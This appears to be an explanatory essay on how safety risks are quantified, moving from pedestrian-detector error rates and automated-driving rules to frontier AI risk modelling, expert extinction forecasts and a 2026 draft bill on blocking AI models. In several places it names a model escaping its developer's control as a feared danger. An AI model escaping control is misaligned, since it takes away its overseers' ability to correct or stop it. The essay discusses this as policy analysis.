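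Suppose a car's camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000. In the white paper's example, the car meets one obstacle a minute in the city, which gives 60 × 10⁻³, or 0.06 failures per hour. That is one failure about every 17 hours. In the countryside it meets one obstacle an hour and fails about once in 1,000 hours. The program and its test result are the same in both places, but the failure rates differ by a factor of 60. The conversion is

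failures per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a miss per encounter

The number of encounters is fairly easy to measure. The chance of a miss is harder, because it depends on whether the test images resemble what the car will meet. Suppose the detector is much worse at night, and the test set contains few night scenes:

| | Chance of a miss | Share of test images | Share of encounters in service |
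|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.05% | 95% | 50% |
| Night | 1.05% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall | | 0.10% missed | 0.55% missed |

In the city, this car would fail 0.33 times an hour, or about once every three hours instead of once every 17.

The calculation also treats one image as one encounter. A camera might take 20 images of a pedestrian before the car has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 20 would be 10⁻⁶⁰. But if the detector misses people because of something that stays the same from image to image, such as a dark coat, the chance could still be close to 10⁻³.

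Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Delseny and colleagues class a missed pedestrian as catastrophic, but a false alarm that makes the car brake when nobody is there only as major. Two detectors can each make ten mistakes on the same test, but one may miss nine pedestrians and the other only one. Most misses would not lead to a collision, because the person may not be in the car's path or a driver may brake. If one miss in 1,000 led to a collision, the city rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. That fraction is a judgement about how people behave, like Boeing's assumption about its pilots.

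Statistical theory helps only a little. One theorem limits how much worse a program can do on new examples than on those it learned from. With confidence 1 − ε, the difference is at most

C₁ × √(V/N) + C₂ × √(ln(1/ε)/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, V measures how complex the program is, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a large neural network with a V of 10⁵ requires at least 10¹⁵ examples to keep the difference to about 10⁻⁵. Collecting them at a thousand images a second would take over 30,000 years.

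A separate test set needs far fewer images. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, 300,000 test images without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵. But both results assume that the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, so neither would reveal the problem at night.

Many programs also attach a score to each answer, such as 0.99 for "pedestrian". Answers with a score of 0.99 aren't necessarily right 99% of the time, even if the scores add up to 1 like probabilities. Some deliberately altered images get a wrong answer with a very high score. Developers can improve the scores' calibration by adjusting them to match the results on a further set of examples, but again only for conditions like those in the examples.

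### What kind of probability should the applicant report?

Under the car industry's standard ISO 26262, hardware can have random and systematic errors, while software has only systematic ones. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned software has both, partly because small changes in the training examples can change its answers. They think its specification should therefore include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware specification does. They say neither ISO 26262 nor the aviation standard DO-178C properly addresses these errors.

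They regard subjective probability as the most appropriate interpretation of the numbers in a safety analysis when events are rare or unprecedented, though they say it has its own problems. They also want analysts to state which interpretation each analysis uses. Like Watson, they see probability as a tool for building an argument, not a property of the world.

An authority would find it useful if applicants stated whether a reported probability is a frequency or a belief. Suppose an applicant reports a 10⁻³ chance that its system misses a pedestrian. If this is the frequency on a test set, the authority can ask for the images and count again. If it is the engineers' belief about next winter in Oslo, the authority needs their reasons for thinking that the test images resemble Oslo in winter. The white paper doesn't say whose belief should count when the applicant and the authority disagree.

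According to Delseny and colleagues, engineers don't quantify the uncertainty in traditional safety assessments. They make pessimistic assumptions, consider only foreseeable conditions, analyse the same system in several ways, and revise the assessment after accidents. Foreseeable conditions are harder to list for a car on a public road than for a valve in a plant.

An applicant can also add safeguards around the learned component. For example, a monitor can hand control to a simpler program when the camera images differ too much from the training images. Delseny and colleagues warned that such monitors were still a research topic and not guaranteed to be reliable. Adding a second, independent detector is also difficult. Engineers generally use machine learning for tasks that no conventional program does as well, so the second detector would probably be learned too, and both may miss the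 same pedestrian.

### Is the car as safe as a careful driver?

European rules for automated vehicles compare the vehicle with a human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver in the conditions they are designed for. Both require evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

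Manufacturers must also meet technical requirements, for instance on how the vehicle brakes in certain situations, and document their own tests. The rules allow some risk to remain. Under the UN regulation, the vehicle has to avoid only those collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

Comparing an automated car with a competent and careful driver resembles the railway's comparison with a reference system, except that nobody keeps separate accident records for such drivers. Suppose all drivers together cause one injury accident per million kilometres, half of these accidents involve careless driving, and careful drivers cover 80% of the distance. Careful drivers then cause about 0.63 accidents per million kilometres (0.5/0.8). An automated car with a rate of 0.8 would be safer than the average driver but would fail the comparison. If careful drivers covered only 60% of the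 distance, their rate would be about 0.83 and the same car would pass. Someone has to estimate this share, so whether the car counts as safe enough can depend on a judgement about human drivers.

Nolte and colleagues complain that neither regulation defines "risk" or "safety", so manufacturers and authorities can interpret the terms differently. They also point out that a very cautious vehicle would be less useful. Few people would want to travel in a car that stopped for every shadow, even if it rarely hit anyone.

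### General-purpose models have no fixed task

A pedestrian detector does one task, and testers can count its errors. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on computers. There is little accident history for the dangers people worry about most, which include attackers using a model to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and a model escaping its developer's control.

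Approval rules are still being developed. The European Commission approved a code of practice for these models, but it is formally voluntary, as *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. In the United States, members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

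Developers mostly publish what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it doesn't measure how likely harm is or how bad it would be. They want developers to set out the steps by which each source of danger could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is.

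Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The expected harm is £20 million a year. Tests then show that a new model would raise the success rate to 3%.

| What else changes | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 3% | £30m |
| Five times as many people try | 5,000 | 3% | £150m |
| Defenders use the model too | 1,000 | 1% | £10m |

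The test result is the same in all three rows. As with the pedestrian detector, estimating the risk from it requires information about the world outside the test, and here most of that information consists of judgements about what attackers and defenders will do.

Touzet and colleagues also complain that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between steps in an attack. If the same skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step, multiplying the steps' probabilities underestimates the probability of a successful attack, as it did for joint failures of the flight computers.

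They propose structured expert elicitation, including checks of the experts' calibration, where data are missing. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit set in advance. The regulator would then be relying on the total risk estimate, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to do in 1979, and analysts would again have a reason to stop looking for more risks once their estimate was below the limit.

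Touzet and colleagues do not want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because their internal workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

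Several research groups have adapted safety cases to advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues think these can't replace a risk model, because they don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely harm is. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident in a safety case's claim that a model's safeguards stop beginners from getting help with a weapon. That figure doesn't measure how many beginners will try, or what would happen if the claim were false. A regulator would need separate evidence about the remaining 5%, much like the fall-back claims for airliners.

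### How much do expert forecasts of AI disaster differ?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters" estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Participants spent months on the questions, wrote down their reasons and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind that they know of, and report these results:

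| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Exchanging arguments therefore narrowed the range much less than shared assumptions about pipe lengths did for the ammonia plant.

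Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events or a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that anyone's judgement on this question is better than anyone else's.

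A good track record is weak evidence that someone estimates small probabilities accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports anything below 1%. With the squared score described earlier, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Even with a score that penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. It is therefore hard to tell from results whether an applicant has understated a risk or a campaigner has overstated one.

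They also make a political argument. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but say a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. Those who want to restrict AI development must therefore justify their probabilities, and until they do, governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is close to the distinction between the ticketing backup and the signalling system, except that here the party with the unproven probability wants to restrict development.

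Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Dismissing a real danger of extinction would be far worse than investigating a false one, so people who want to dismiss the danger bear the burden of proof and need very strong evidence. Price accepts that the probabilities are imprecise and contested. But when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with the estimates they have, as NASA did when it had to decide whether to launch the shuttle without large trials to settle its risk.

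One objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Price replies that society has to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think those probabilities have no basis.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But that rate is per flight, and nobody has said what would count as a "flight" for AI. The limit would be stricter if it applied to the whole of AI development than if it applied to each release of a new model.

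The two positions conflict less over modest precautions than over bans. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk and is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%. Both groups' median estimates are above that threshold, so a government that trusted either group wouldn't have to choose between them. If a more burdensome restriction were worthwhile only above 1%, only the AI experts' median would be high enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that neither figure can justify the restriction. But they also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commenting on their essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.

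Even if people agreed on a probability, they would still have to decide how much risk people should accept. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) says that probabilities can inform this judgement but can't settle it. It also reports Winner's argument that calling something a "risk" instead of a "danger" invites long analyses, during which the danger remains and its critics have to prove that it is unacceptable.

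### When the government has to prove the danger

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic circulated a bill in the US Congress that would put this burden on the government. Politico published the confidential draft in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

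According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine the models. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

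The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everyone has the same evidence. Suppose keeping a model available has a benefit of 1 and a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm. Keeping the model available then breaks even if the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻³, but experts can defend any probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻².

| Who has to prove their case | What they have to rule out | Result if they can't |
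|---|---|---|
| The developer | Probabilities above 10⁻³ | The model stays off the market |
| The government | Probabilities below 10⁻³ | The model stays in use |

Neither side can rule out enough of the range. A railway with new signalling would have to wait, while the AI developer could carry on.

The usual complaints about subjective probability, that there are few accidents to point to and that experts disagree, would now count against the government. The numbers that Stanciuc reports define how large the harm must be but not how probable, so a judge would have to decide whether a contested 1% made a risk "imminent". The developer would still know the most about the model. The draft requires evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but evaluators would certify their own qualifications and could take payment from developers, as long as it didn't depend on the result.

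Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended a demanding standard in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compares the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The concern about abuse has some force, because an official who could block a model on a personal estimate might use that power against a company the government disliked.

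Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that even in workplace safety cases, an official can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a rival bill from July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

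An earlier policy paper by Anthropic (2026) listed several ways to limit the government's power. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, including a well-supported subjective probability. It could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding by the developer or its evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

Another option in the same paper would let the government impose temporary measures when a catastrophe seemed imminent. The government would have to reverse them after a set period unless a court upheld them. An official could act briefly on an estimate that nobody else had accepted, but would need to convince a court with evidence to keep the model blocked.
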